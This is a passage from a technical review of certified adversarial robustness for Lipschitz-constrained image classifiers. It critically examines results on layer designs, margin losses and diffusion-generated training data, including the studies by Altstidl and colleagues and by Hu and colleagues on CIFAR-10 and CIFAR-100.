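These neurons are hard to train because each output depends on only one coordinate at a time. In the example, a small change to the first coordinate has no effect on the output, so training gets no signal from it. SortNet, a later design from the same group, sorts the absolute differences from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, the example gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, and both coordinates now affect the output. Neither the sorting nor the weighted sum can magnify the largest change, so SortNet is also 1-Lipschitz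 in ℓ∞. Giving all the weight to the largest difference turns it back into an ℓ∞-dist Net.

### Training for a margin

Training has to enlarge the margins, because a known Lipschitz constant doesn't make them large. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this by scaling up its scores, so training has to move the decision boundary away from the images.

One method subtracts an offset m from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss, so that the network has to win by more than m to get a low loss. Prach and Lampert also divide the scores by a temperature t:

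loss = t · log(1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp((F_j − F_y + m)/t)).

With a small t, the loss is nearly zero when the margin is well above m, and grows almost linearly as the margin falls below m. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of √2 ε certifies radius ε, so m determines the radius the network is trained to certify. Prach trained the same small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with different values of the offset m, changing t in proportion.

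| Offset m | Radius aimed for | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 0.06 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| √2/4 | 0.25 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2 | 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4√2 | 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16√2 | 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Raising the offset in the loss from √2/4 to √2 barely affects certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, but it adds 15 points at 108/255 and lowers clean accuracy by 7 points. Two papers' results at the larger radius may therefore differ because of the loss rather than the layer design.

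GloRo, which Klas Leino and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead adds an extra class meaning "not certified". Its score is the second-highest ordinary score plus √2 L ε. In the earlier example with scores 3.10 and 2.80, the extra class scores 3.00 at ε = 36/255, which is below the top score, so the image has a certificate. At ε = 72/255 the extra class has the highest score, 3.20, and the image is not certified. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the scores, including the extra one, so the loss is lower when predictions are both correct and certified.

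GloRo estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and multiplies the estimates to get L, so it doesn't need orthogonal layers. Because L appears in the loss, training also reduces it. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for convolutions, where orthogonalization would require Fourier transforms. It uses orthogonal matrices for the dense layers, in which every output depends on every input.

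Newer losses distribute the available margin more selectively. EMMA adapts the offset to the strongest rival class of each image, and the loss used with BRO puts less weight on images whose margins are already large.

### Where the computation goes

Orthogonalization depends only on the weights, which are fixed after training, so most designs can then compute the orthogonal matrices once and store them. Training requires repeating the orthogonalization at every step and backpropagating through it to update the unconstrained matrix.

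Prach and colleagues compared seven designs using the same basic architecture and loss. The networks had from about 1.5 million to 100 million weights, and each trained for at most 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

| Design | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 59.1% | 60.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | 58.5% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
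| Cayley | 59.5% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| CPL | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 63.4% | 64.6% | 58.7% | out of memory |
| SLL | 61.0% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| SOC | 61.3% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |

LOT does best at the two smaller sizes and worst at medium size, probably because the medium network completed too few passes over the data in 24 hours. The large network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory. By the paper's formula, ten Newton iterations in one layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid require storing roughly 168 million intermediate numbers, while a standard 3 by 3 kernel for that layer has only 36,864 weights.

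CPL took only slightly longer per training epoch than a standard convolutional network, and SOC took about three times as long. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions, whereas SOC still applies several convolutions per layer. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, and SOC for users with plenty of computing power.

These results date from 2024 and don't cover BRO, Cholesky orthogonalization or LipNeXt. Cholesky orthogonalization is fast for dense layers. Hu and colleagues compared networks that differed only in those layers and measured 32.4 seconds per epoch with Cholesky, 37.8 with Cayley and 51.2 with the matrix exponential. Cholesky and the exponential gave the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, and Cayley's was 0.9 points lower.

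Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs by performance in their tutorial, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius. They also note that the attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Underfitting

Lipschitz networks often underfit, meaning they fail to fit even their training images, which large ordinary networks can usually memorise. Hu and colleagues started from a network with residual blocks and found that earlier attempts to add more than about a dozen blocks had brought little benefit. At that size, the network still couldn't overfit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

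The constraint itself is part of the reason. An ordinary network can fit an atypical photograph by changing its scores steeply around it. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the difference between two class scores can change by at most √2 d between images a distance d apart, so fitting an odd or mislabelled photograph reduces the margins of images near it. Hu and colleagues also suspect that slack in the layer bounds multiplies with depth and makes very deep networks too smooth. Adding dense layers raised certified accuracy more effectively than adding blocks, without much overfitting.

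*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) likewise observes that 1-Lipschitz networks seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. It introduces an activation function that can represent functions MinMax networks cannot. But Prach reports that this theoretical advantage hardly improved accuracy, so MinMax is probably not the main bottleneck. He also found that one can robustly overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, so underfitting isn't inevitable.

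Xu and colleagues found that extra data helped even a network that can't fit 50,000 images. They used one LOT network to label unlabelled images and trained another on the enlarged set. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 rose from 36.04% to 42.39%. The 36.04% matches the figure Hu and colleagues list for SOC, so some of the gain may come from LOT's layers rather than the extra images.

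## Four Lipschitz networks trained on up to ten million generated images

Altstidl and colleagues separated the effect of extra images from that of the network design. They trained each of four existing Lipschitz networks with and without images from a diffusion model, under otherwise equal conditions. They also varied the number of generated images, the size of the networks and the length of training.

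### The networks and the pools of images

The four networks were the two best designs for each of two threat models on a public leaderboard of certified defences: ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet for ℓ∞ at 8/255, and LOT and GloroNet for ℓ2 at 36/255.

GloroNet is their name for a network that Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. Each block adds the output of a single convolution to the block's input. The whole block is therefore a convolution, and its Lipschitz constant can be estimated directly. For an ordinary residual block, the usual bound is the sum of the two branches' constants, which is too high. Training uses the GloRo method with the EMMA loss.

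The generated images were made with EDM, without any outside photographs, and Wang and colleagues had used them for adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues formed pools of 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 500,000, one million, five million and ten million images. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they drew the one million from the five million without filtering, so that the pools would not differ in quality.

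Each epoch of 50,000 images contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones. Because the generated images replace real ones, they add no training time.

Each run took one to two days on an A100 graphics processor, and the whole study took about 5,000 processor-hours, so Altstidl and colleagues ran each setting only once. Since a new random seed or a small change to the settings can shift certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a smaller difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one setting is better.

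### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the best certified accuracy that each design reached in any setting, together with the clean accuracy of the same run.

| Network | Clean, real images only | Certified, real images only | Clean, with generated images | Certified, with generated images | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 57.34% | 34.25% | 62.02% | 37.53% | 3.28 points |
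| SortNet | 53.38% | 39.72% | 54.75% | 41.78% | 2.06 points |
| LOT | 77.21% | 64.53% | 81.42% | 69.05% | 4.52 points |
| GloroNet | 79.33% | 65.21% | 80.28% | 68.12% | 2.91 points |

All four gains are larger than the shift that a change of seed might cause. The full results are more convincing than any single row. Altstidl and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of design, size, dropout setting and training length, each with pools of one, five and ten million generated images. In all 81 comparisons, the network trained with generated images had higher certified accuracy than the same network trained without them, by 0.63 to 5.28 points.

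The largest of these, 5.28 points, is the paper's headline gain. It comes from SortNet, whose gain in the table is only 2.06 points. The two figures differ because of dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each training step to make individual images harder to memorise. The headline figure compares two runs of 6,000 epochs without dropout, one with generated images (41.78%) and one without (36.50%). But SortNet needs dropout when it trains on real images alone, and it reached 39.72% with dropout and 3,000 epochs. So 3.22 of the 5.28 points only make up for the poor settings of the run without generated images.

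Altstidl and colleagues also compare their results with the best certified accuracies published earlier. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the published figure for SortNet was 40.39%, slightly higher than they got when they retrained it, so their lead over published work is 1.39 points. At ℓ2 36/255, the lead is 3.95 points.

Generated images did not consistently narrow the gap between clean and certified accuracy. After 600 epochs, they had raised both accuracies of the large LOT network by nearly 5 points, to 81.42% clean and 69.05% certified, which left the gap almost unchanged (12.2 points before, 12.4 after). For the large GloroNet after 2,400 epochs, the gap fell from 14.1 to 12.2 points.

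The ℓ2 result was not a record by the time of publication. The 2023 preprint of *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, stated that nobody had yet combined generated images with deterministic certified training. Hu and colleagues reported doing so the same year, with a wider version of the network that GloroNet is based on. Images from an older diffusion model raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.9% to 70.1%. The published version of *Raising the Bar* acknowledges this in its conclusion and calls the 70.1% slightly better, but its abstract still claims the state of the art for both threat models. The study's main contribution is therefore the comparison across designs, pool sizes and training lengths. Hu and colleagues' gain of 3.2 points is close to GloroNet's 2.91, which suggests that the effect doesn't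 depend on one team's training code.

### Results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has only 500 real training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so one might expect extra images to help more. Altstidl and colleagues ran one version of each design, with these results:

| Network | Clean, real images only | Certified, real images only | Clean, with generated images | Certified, with generated images |
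|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 25.99% | 9.36% | 27.73% | 10.47% |
| SortNet, no dropout | 24.93% | 9.20% | 27.58% | 17.28% |
| LOT, large | 46.60% | 32.92% | 50.68% | 36.56% |
| GloroNet, large | 51.57% | 36.41% | 51.71% | 38.90% |

SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 nearly doubled, but this comparison probably has the same weakness as the headline CIFAR-10 figure. The paper gives no CIFAR-100 result for SortNet with dropout, and without dropout or generated images SortNet did slightly worse than ℓ∞-dist Net. On CIFAR-10, SortNet's best run on real images was more than 5 points ahead of ℓ∞-dist Net. Dropout might have produced some of the 8.08-point gain on CIFAR-100 without any new data.

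The other three designs gained between 1.1 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, less than on CIFAR-10. As a proportion of their starting accuracy, which was lower on CIFAR-100, LOT and GloroNet gained more than on CIFAR-10. Altstidl and colleagues did not extend the training on CIFAR-100, which may have limited the gains, since longer training made the generated images considerably more useful on CIFAR-10.

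### Training length, size and mixing ratio

The next table gives LOT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with real images only and with the pool of five million. The small, medium and large networks have 10, 20 and 40 layers.

| Network | Images | 200 epochs | 400 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Real only | 63.45% | 63.48% | 63.81% |
| Small | With generated | 65.93% | 67.42% | 68.00% |
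| Medium | Real only | 63.38% | 63.93% | 63.63% |
| Medium | With generated | 66.95% | 68.17% | 68.66% |
| Large | Real only | 64.53% | 64.47% | 64.39% |
| Large | With generated | 67.47% | 68.66% | 69.05% |

Tripling the training length adds between 1.6 and 2.1 points with generated images and almost nothing without them. Altstidl and colleagues found that training length had the most consistent effect of all the settings they varied. A study that adds generated images but keeps the original training length will therefore underestimate how much the images help.

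Longer training also did little harm. Even when a network finished training worse than its earlier best, its certified accuracy had fallen by less than half a point. The drop was 9 points when Wang and colleagues ran adversarial training without extra images, so the certified networks had far less overfitting for generated images to remove.

Larger networks did slightly better. At 600 epochs, going from 10 to 40 layers raised LOT's certified accuracy by 1.05 points with generated images and by 0.58 without them. GloroNet's size had more effect on its gain from generated images in longer runs. After 800 epochs, the largest gain was about 2 points at every size, while after 2,400 epochs it ranged from 2.3 points for the second-smallest network to 2.9 for the largest. Altstidl and colleagues did not enlarge the two ℓ∞ networks, because those networks' layers are mostly dense and the computation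 grows with the square of the width.

The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the weight updates at each stage of training, had about as much effect as network size. The original training recipe for LOT lowered the learning rate in a few abrupt steps. Lowering it smoothly along a cosine curve raised certified accuracy by up to 1.12 points when training included generated images.

These differences change the ranking of the designs. The best GloroNet beats the best LOT by 0.68 points with real images only, but loses to it by 0.93 with generated images. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that LOT may therefore be the better design, contrary to the original papers. That conclusion is shaky because both differences are within the range that they attribute to seeds and small adjustments, and because the wider network of Hu and colleagues did better than either.

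Altstidl and colleagues tested ℓ∞-dist Net and the small LOT network with different proportions of generated images in each batch. Clean accuracy levelled off at 60% generated images and certified accuracy at 70%. Networks trained on generated images alone did better than networks trained on real images alone. This is a little surprising, because the diffusion model was trained only on those same real images. The reason may be that the real set has only 50,000 images, so a network trained on it alone for 600 epochs processes each image 600 times.

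In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger network. The network's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 69.2% with only real images, 75.4% with only generated images and 78.1% with three generated images for each real one, so including real images still added 2.7 points. Altstidl and colleagues found that removing the last real images had a smaller effect than earlier studies had reported for adversarial training.

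### The link with the generalization gap

The generalization gap is a network's accuracy on clean training images minus its accuracy on clean test images. A network that classifies 90% of its training images correctly but only 77% of its test images has a gap of 13 points. Altstidl and colleagues suspected that generated images help most where this gap is large, since a large gap suggests the network has overfitted its training images.

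SortNet is the clearest example. After 3,000 epochs on real images, its gap was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 points without. Generated images then raised its certified accuracy by up to 1.60 points with dropout and up to 4.27 points without. But the two versions ended up at 41.32% and 41.71%, too close to distinguish with one run each. Removing dropout widened the gap and lowered the starting accuracy, and generated images then made up for both. A large gap therefore suggests that a network has much to gain from generated images, but not that its final certified accuracy will be high.

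Across all their runs, Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose most where the gap shrank most. They fitted a straight line for each design. The slopes were similar except for ℓ∞-dist Net, but the lines lay at different heights. To predict the gain for a new design, one would need at least one run with generated images to find the height of its line.

The preprint made the stronger claim that the gap before any generated images were added was a good predictor of the gain. The published version relates the gain to the reduction in the gap, which one can only measure after training with generated images. The relation is therefore more useful for explaining results than for deciding in advance whether generated images are worth trying.

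Hu and colleagues offer another explanation for why generated images help. They noticed that networks fit generated images faster than real ones, and concluded that generated images are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network that has fewer unusual images to fit can use more of its limited capacity to separate the classes by a wide margin.

Both explanations may be partly right. Altstidl and colleagues found that the number of different generated images matters up to about one million, and that the generalization gap shrinks as the number grows. Generated images make up 70% of every epoch whatever the size of the pool, so pool size should hardly matter if easiness were their only benefit. This suggests that variety helps too.

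### Does the benefit stop at one million images?

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that using more than one million generated images brings no further improvement, whatever the size of the network. In their conference talk slides, they describe "clear limits to the scalability of certified adversarial robustness".

Altstidl and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from the same figures in their preprint, writing that one million generated images was "not optimal in most scenarios". Brau and colleagues also read the results differently, citing the published study for the claim that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples. The table gives the results for the longest training runs, using the large versions of LOT and GloroNet and the version of SortNet without dropout. The second column is the number of epochs times 35,000.

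| Network | Generated images processed | Pool of 1 million | Pool of 5 million | Pool of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 56 million | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet | 210 million | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| LOT | 21 million | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet | 84 million | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |

Beyond one million generated images, ℓ∞-dist Net gets slightly worse with each larger pool, and the other three designs show no clear trend. LOT's three results differ by at most 0.12 points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images. One run per setting is too few to tell from such a small difference whether a larger pool helped.

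Averaging over many settings gives a better test because random variation in individual runs tends to cancel out. Across the 27 combinations, going from one million to ten million images raised certified accuracy 18 times and lowered it 9 times, with an average change of +0.03 points. For LOT alone, accuracy rose in eight of nine combinations, and the average change was +0.17 points. But when Altstidl and colleagues trained the same nine combinations with the original step schedule, the average change was −0.02 points. Any benefit from the extra nine million images was therefore very small in these experiments.

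The same increase helped adversarial training more, adding 0.84 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Altstidl and colleagues instead compare their results with Gowal and colleagues' gains of about 2.5 points, which came from a hundredfold increase and longer training. This comparison exaggerates the difference between certified and adversarial training.

The saturation claim is also limited by how the epochs work. In 600 epochs, LOT processes 21 million generated images, which is about 21 passes through a pool of one million but only about two through a pool of ten million. In 200 epochs, it processes only seven million, so at least three million images in the largest pool are never used. A larger pool can help only if the network would otherwise repeat the smaller one until it stops learning anything useful from it. LOT was still improving after 21 passes through one million images,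 so it may not have reached that point.

For the large LOT network, the pool of ten million led the pool of one million by 0.24 points at 200 epochs, 0.12 at 400 and 0.10 at 600. If repetition were starting to hurt, this lead should have grown with longer training. SortNet is a stricter test, because its 6,000 epochs go through the pool of one million about 210 times, and it still does no better with ten million.

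One million images were therefore enough for these networks at these training lengths. The experiments don't show that one million would be enough for a larger network or for LOT trained ten times as long. The figure is approximate, because the next smaller and larger pools had 500,000 and five million images.

### Which images gained a certificate, and which certificates are wrong

For their best LOT and SortNet models, Altstidl and colleagues sorted the 10,000 test images by whether the prediction was correct and whether the certificate reached the required radius. The LOT counts match the accuracies above. The SortNet counts give a certified accuracy of 41.54% instead of 41.78%, so they may come from a slightly different copy of the network.

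| Outcome | LOT, real only | LOT, with generated | SortNet, real only | SortNet, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 6,453 | 6,905 | 3,696 | 4,154 |
| Correct, not certified | 1,268 | 1,237 | 1,933 | 1,322 |
| Wrong and certified | 860 | 667 | 1,267 | 2,073 |
| Wrong, not certified | 1,419 | 1,191 | 3,104 | 2,451 |

Altstidl and colleagues attribute LOT's gain to better generalization on clean images, because the certified radii have much the same distribution with and without generated images. An image-by-image comparison shows that, of the 452 images LOT gained in the first row, a net 352 are images that both versions classify correctly but only the version trained with generated images certifies. The other 100 come from predictions that changed from wrong to correct, minus those that changed the other way.

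The two accounts are compatible. If margins rise a little across the test set, some correct but uncertified images gain a certificate, and some misclassified images become correct but uncertified. The second group replaces the first, so the distribution of radii among correct images hardly changes.

With generated images, SortNet by contrast classified 153 fewer test images correctly but certified 458 more of its correct predictions. Its certified radii grew for both correct and incorrect predictions. In both networks, many images had radii far larger than required, and the excess does not raise certified accuracy at the required radius. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that future training methods aim for a smaller radius on such images.

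When trained with generated images, LOT had valid certificates for 667 wrong predictions, and SortNet for 2,073. The share of LOT's certified predictions that were wrong fell from 11.8% without generated images to 8.8% with them.

For SortNet, the share of certified predictions that were wrong rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Training on generated images increased its total number of certificates by 1,264, with wrong predictions accounting for 806 of the increase and correct ones for 458. Certified accuracy counts only certificates for correct predictions, so it clearly improved. But someone who took a certificate as a sign that SortNet's prediction was correct would be wrong more often with the network trained on generated images.

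## Generated images combined with larger Lipschitz networks

Altstidl and colleagues left four existing designs unchanged and gained between 2 and 4.5 points of certified accuracy from generated images. Kai Hu and colleagues changed both the network and the images, and gained more. LiResNet, the 2023 design that Altstidl and colleagues call GloroNet, had reached 70.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The larger network in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reached 78.1%. Certified accuracies below are for this radius unless noted.

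### Residual blocks with a tight bound

The usual bound on the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary residual block, x + g(x), is 1 + K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of g. The block reaches this bound only if some change in x makes g(x) change in the same direction. Hu and colleagues argue this is unlikely, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

The slack in the bound grows quickly with depth. Suppose g halves the size of every change in its input and turns it to a perpendicular direction. The block then stretches changes by √1.25, or about 1.12, while the bound is 1.5. Over 12 such blocks, the bound reaches about 130, but the true factor is at most 3.8.

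A LiResNet block, x + Conv(x), avoids this slack because it is a single convolution, with 1 added at the centre of its kernel for each channel. A MinMax activation follows each block.

A LiResNet can therefore compute only functions that a plain convolutional network of the same depth can also compute, but it is much easier to train. With 12 blocks of 256 channels, the plain network reached 59.2% certified accuracy, a network with ordinary residual blocks reached 60.0%, and LiResNet reached 66.3%. At 18 blocks, the plain network failed to train. LiResNet improved slowly with depth, to 66.9% at 30 blocks, and then stopped improving.

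The original GloRo loss penalises only the strongest rival class of each image, and with many classes the strongest rival keeps changing. Early in training, it changed between consecutive epochs for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, against about 10% on CIFAR-10. EMMA, the loss used with LiResNet, instead raises the score of every rival i by r_i K_i, where K_i is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the true class and that rival, and r_i is the image's current certified radius against that rival, limited to between 0 and ε. A rival whose radius falls between these limits is raised until it ties with the true class, so training pushes all the nearby boundaries away at once. EMMA gained 0.1 points over the original loss on CIFAR-10 and more than a point on Tiny-ImageNet.

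### Adding capacity with dense layers

Adding more residual blocks helped little, so Hu and colleagues added eight dense layers of 2,048 neurons near the end of the network. Each dense layer has about 4.2 million weights and uses each weight once per image. A 3 by 3 convolution with 512 channels has only 2.4 million weights, but it reuses them at every position on LiResNet's 16 by 16 grid, so it requires about 144 times as many multiplications as a dense layer. The eight dense layers add 34 million weights to LiResNet's 49 million with little extra computation.

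They keep these layers orthogonal with the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a symmetric positive definite matrix as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. (This L is a matrix, not a Lipschitz constant.) The layer works as follows:

1. Take an unconstrained square matrix V and form U = I + V.
2. Decompose UUᵀ into LLᵀ.
3. Solve LW = U for W, and use W as the layer's weights.

Then WWᵀ = L⁻¹(UUᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I, so W is orthogonal. The Gram–Schmidt process, which makes the rows of a matrix perpendicular one after another, gives the same result. For example, if U has rows (3, 4) and (1, 0), the first row of W is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along this row and rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives the second row, (0.8, −0.6).

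Adding I makes each layer start close to the identity when V is small, which helps when several such layers are stacked. Hu and colleagues call the layers CHORD (Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense) and the network CHORD LiResNet. The network's convolutions still use GloRo.

The table follows the changes from the old network to the new one. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
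|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with generated images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Add eight dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonalize the existing dense layer | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Turn the eight new layers into CHORD layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Use better generated images, and more of them | 78.1% | 50.1% |

Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight added only another 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. Layers that mix information between distant positions in the image, a substitute for the attention layers of transformers, also added at most 0.3 points.

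### Separating the network from the images

The abstract of *A Recipe* claims an improvement of up to 8.5 points, which is the sum of the steps on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the steps add up to 8.1 points, 5.6 from the network and 2.5 from the images. But the baseline already used generated images, so the 2.5 points measure only the benefit of a better supply of them. Measuring the total benefit of generated images requires comparing each network with and without them.

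| Network | Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | Real only | 66.9% | 38.3% |
| LiResNet | Real and older generated | 70.1% | 41.5% |
| CHORD LiResNet | Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet | Real and older generated | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| CHORD LiResNet | Real and best generated | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A larger network and a larger training set evidently improve results more together than the sum of their separate effects. On CIFAR-10, the new layers add 2.3 points with real images only and 5.5 with the older generated images. Those images add 3.2 points to the old network and 6.4 to the new one. The difference is larger on CIFAR-100, where the new layers add 0.7 points without generated images and 5.0 with them.

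Brau and colleagues write that generated samples raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points in some cases. If they mean the headline gain, they are crediting the images with an improvement that came mostly from the network. The figure is still about right for CHORD LiResNet, which improves from 69.2% to 78.1% with the best generated images, a gain of 8.9 points. It is far too high for the original LiResNet.

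Two differences in training complicate the comparison. CHORD LiResNet was trained for radii up to 108/255 and the original up to 72/255, which may have lowered the newer network's accuracy at 36/255. CHORD LiResNet also added generated images to the real ones, whereas Altstidl and colleagues substituted them for real ones. CHORD LiResNet's final batches hold 256 real and 768 generated images, four times as many per step as LiResNet's 256 real images. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, however, because tripling the training length on real images alone barely helped LOT.

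Hu and colleagues measured 82.3% accuracy for CHORD LiResNet under AutoAttack at 36/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between 78.1%, the certified accuracy, and 82.3%. At 108/255 the interval is wider, from 53.5% to 69.6%.

The result also narrows the gap to randomized smoothing. At radius 0.25, CHORD LiResNet certifies 69.5% of test images, using one pass per image, compared with 76.7% for Carlini and colleagues' best smoothed classifier without outside data. At radius 1, a version trained for larger changes certifies 35.1%, compared with 36.4%. However, the smoothed classifier had no generated training images, which gives the Lipschitz network an advantage in this comparison.

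### A filter trained on outside photographs

LiResNet's generated images came from an improved version of DDPM trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. For CHORD LiResNet, Hu and colleagues switched to EDM, also trained only on CIFAR-10. To filter its images, they took a large classifier that other researchers had pretrained on 940 million outside photographs and fitted only its last layer to CIFAR-10. They then discarded the fifth of the images for which this classifier assigned the lowest probability to the class requested from the diffusion model.

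Outside photographs influenced which images were kept, though not their pixels or labels. The 78.1% result therefore does not strictly come from CIFAR-10 data alone, whereas LiResNet's 70.1% does.

Hu and colleagues did compare filtered and unfiltered images, using equal numbers of real and generated images:

| Generator | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100, unfiltered | CIFAR-100, filtered |
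|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved DDPM | 75.6% | 75.9% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| EDM | 76.1% | 76.5% | 47.3% | 48.5% |

On CIFAR-10 the filter adds 0.3 or 0.4 points, which could be chance. On CIFAR-100 it adds more than a point with both generators. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which makes the diffusion model more likely to produce an image that doesn't match the requested class.

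No unfiltered run used the final ratio of three generated images to each real image. If the filter matters as little at that ratio as it does with equal numbers, CHORD LiResNet would still reach about 77.7% on CIFAR-10 without it. Even adding the unfiltered EDM images in the table improves on training with real images alone by 6.9 points, so outside information accounts for little of the benefit.

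An outside classifier was probably unnecessary for CIFAR-10. The one used was 94% accurate on the test set, and an ordinary network trained only on CIFAR-10 does about as well. Wang and colleagues had filtered their smaller set with such a network. Filtering matters more for CIFAR-100, so it would be useful to compare the two kinds of filter there. The question also affects LipNeXt, for which Hu and colleagues reused these generated images.

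The largest part of the 2.5-point gain came from using three generated images per real image instead of one, which raised certified accuracy from 76.5% to 78.1%. If every batch kept its 256 real images, the network also processed twice as many images in total, so some of the 1.6 points may come from the extra training rather than the ratio.

### Are generated images easier to learn from?

Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to generated images being easy. Adding them, they argue, lowers the share of hard images, such as outliers and images close to the decision boundary, that use up a Lipschitz network's limited capacity. They contrast this with ordinary classifiers, citing a study in which adding too many generated images lowered test accuracy. An ordinary network can fit hard images without much trouble, and most of them help it generalize, so lowering their share does harm.

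The gain from filtering fits this explanation, because discarding low-scoring images removes hard ones. But it also removes mislabelled ones, which would harm any classifier. The results for the two networks fit less well. If hard images were using up the capacity, extra capacity should help most when training on real images alone, where hard images make up the largest share, but the CHORD layers helped least there. It seems more likely that the larger network had too little data, which is closer to the view of Altstidl and colleagues that generated images act as a regularizer, limiting overfitting.

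Both effects could be present. Removing the hardest real images from the training set, without adding any others, would help separate them. If easiness is what matters, certified accuracy should rise even though the network has fewer images to learn from.

Hu and colleagues also trained on generated images alone. This gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.5% for equal numbers of real and generated images, a drop they attribute to overfitting. They conclude from this that generated images help for some reason other than being better quality than real ones.

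In both studies, generated images alone beat real images alone, but removing real images from the mix entirely hurt the networks of Altstidl and colleagues less than those of Hu and colleagues. Data augmentation may explain the difference. The LiResNet recipe applied strong random distortions to real images but not to generated ones, and Hu and colleagues report few changes to that recipe. If they kept its augmentation settings, their run on generated images alone had no strong augmentation, which could easily cause overfitting.

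Network size is another possible explanation, since CHORD LiResNet has more capacity to learn the peculiarities of a generator than the small LOT network that Altstidl and colleagues used for this test. The filter may also contribute, because it leaves real photographs as the main source of difficult examples, whereas Altstidl and colleagues trained on unfiltered images that still included some difficult ones. I find the augmentation explanation the most plausible, and it is also the easiest to test.

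### BRONet

Bo-Han Lai and co-workers tried to improve on CHORD LiResNet with a new convolution and a new loss, in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Their BRO layer uses the matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has m rows and n columns, with n smaller than m. The matrix reverses every vector that is a combination of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to those columns unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), the vector (3, 1) splits into (2, 2), which lies along V, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Reversing the first part gives (−1, −3), which has the same length as (3, 1).

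V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V of full rank always gives W = −I, so training couldn't change W. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it can't produce a quarter turn in the plane, although two reflections in a row can. But it inverts only an n by n matrix, which saves time and memory. Like the Cayley layer, it does this separately for each frequency after a Fourier transform.

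The loss starts from the one with offset m and temperature t that Prach and Lampert used. Let p be the probability of the true class after subtracting the offset from its score and dividing all scores by t. The logit-annealing loss is

−t (1 − p)^β log p,

and β = 0 gives the older loss. The extra factor makes the loss fade faster once an image has a comfortable margin. With β = 2, for example, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.99. Training can then concentrate on images that still need a larger margin. On CIFAR-100, the new loss gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy and 0.275 for cross-entropy with a reward for large margins.

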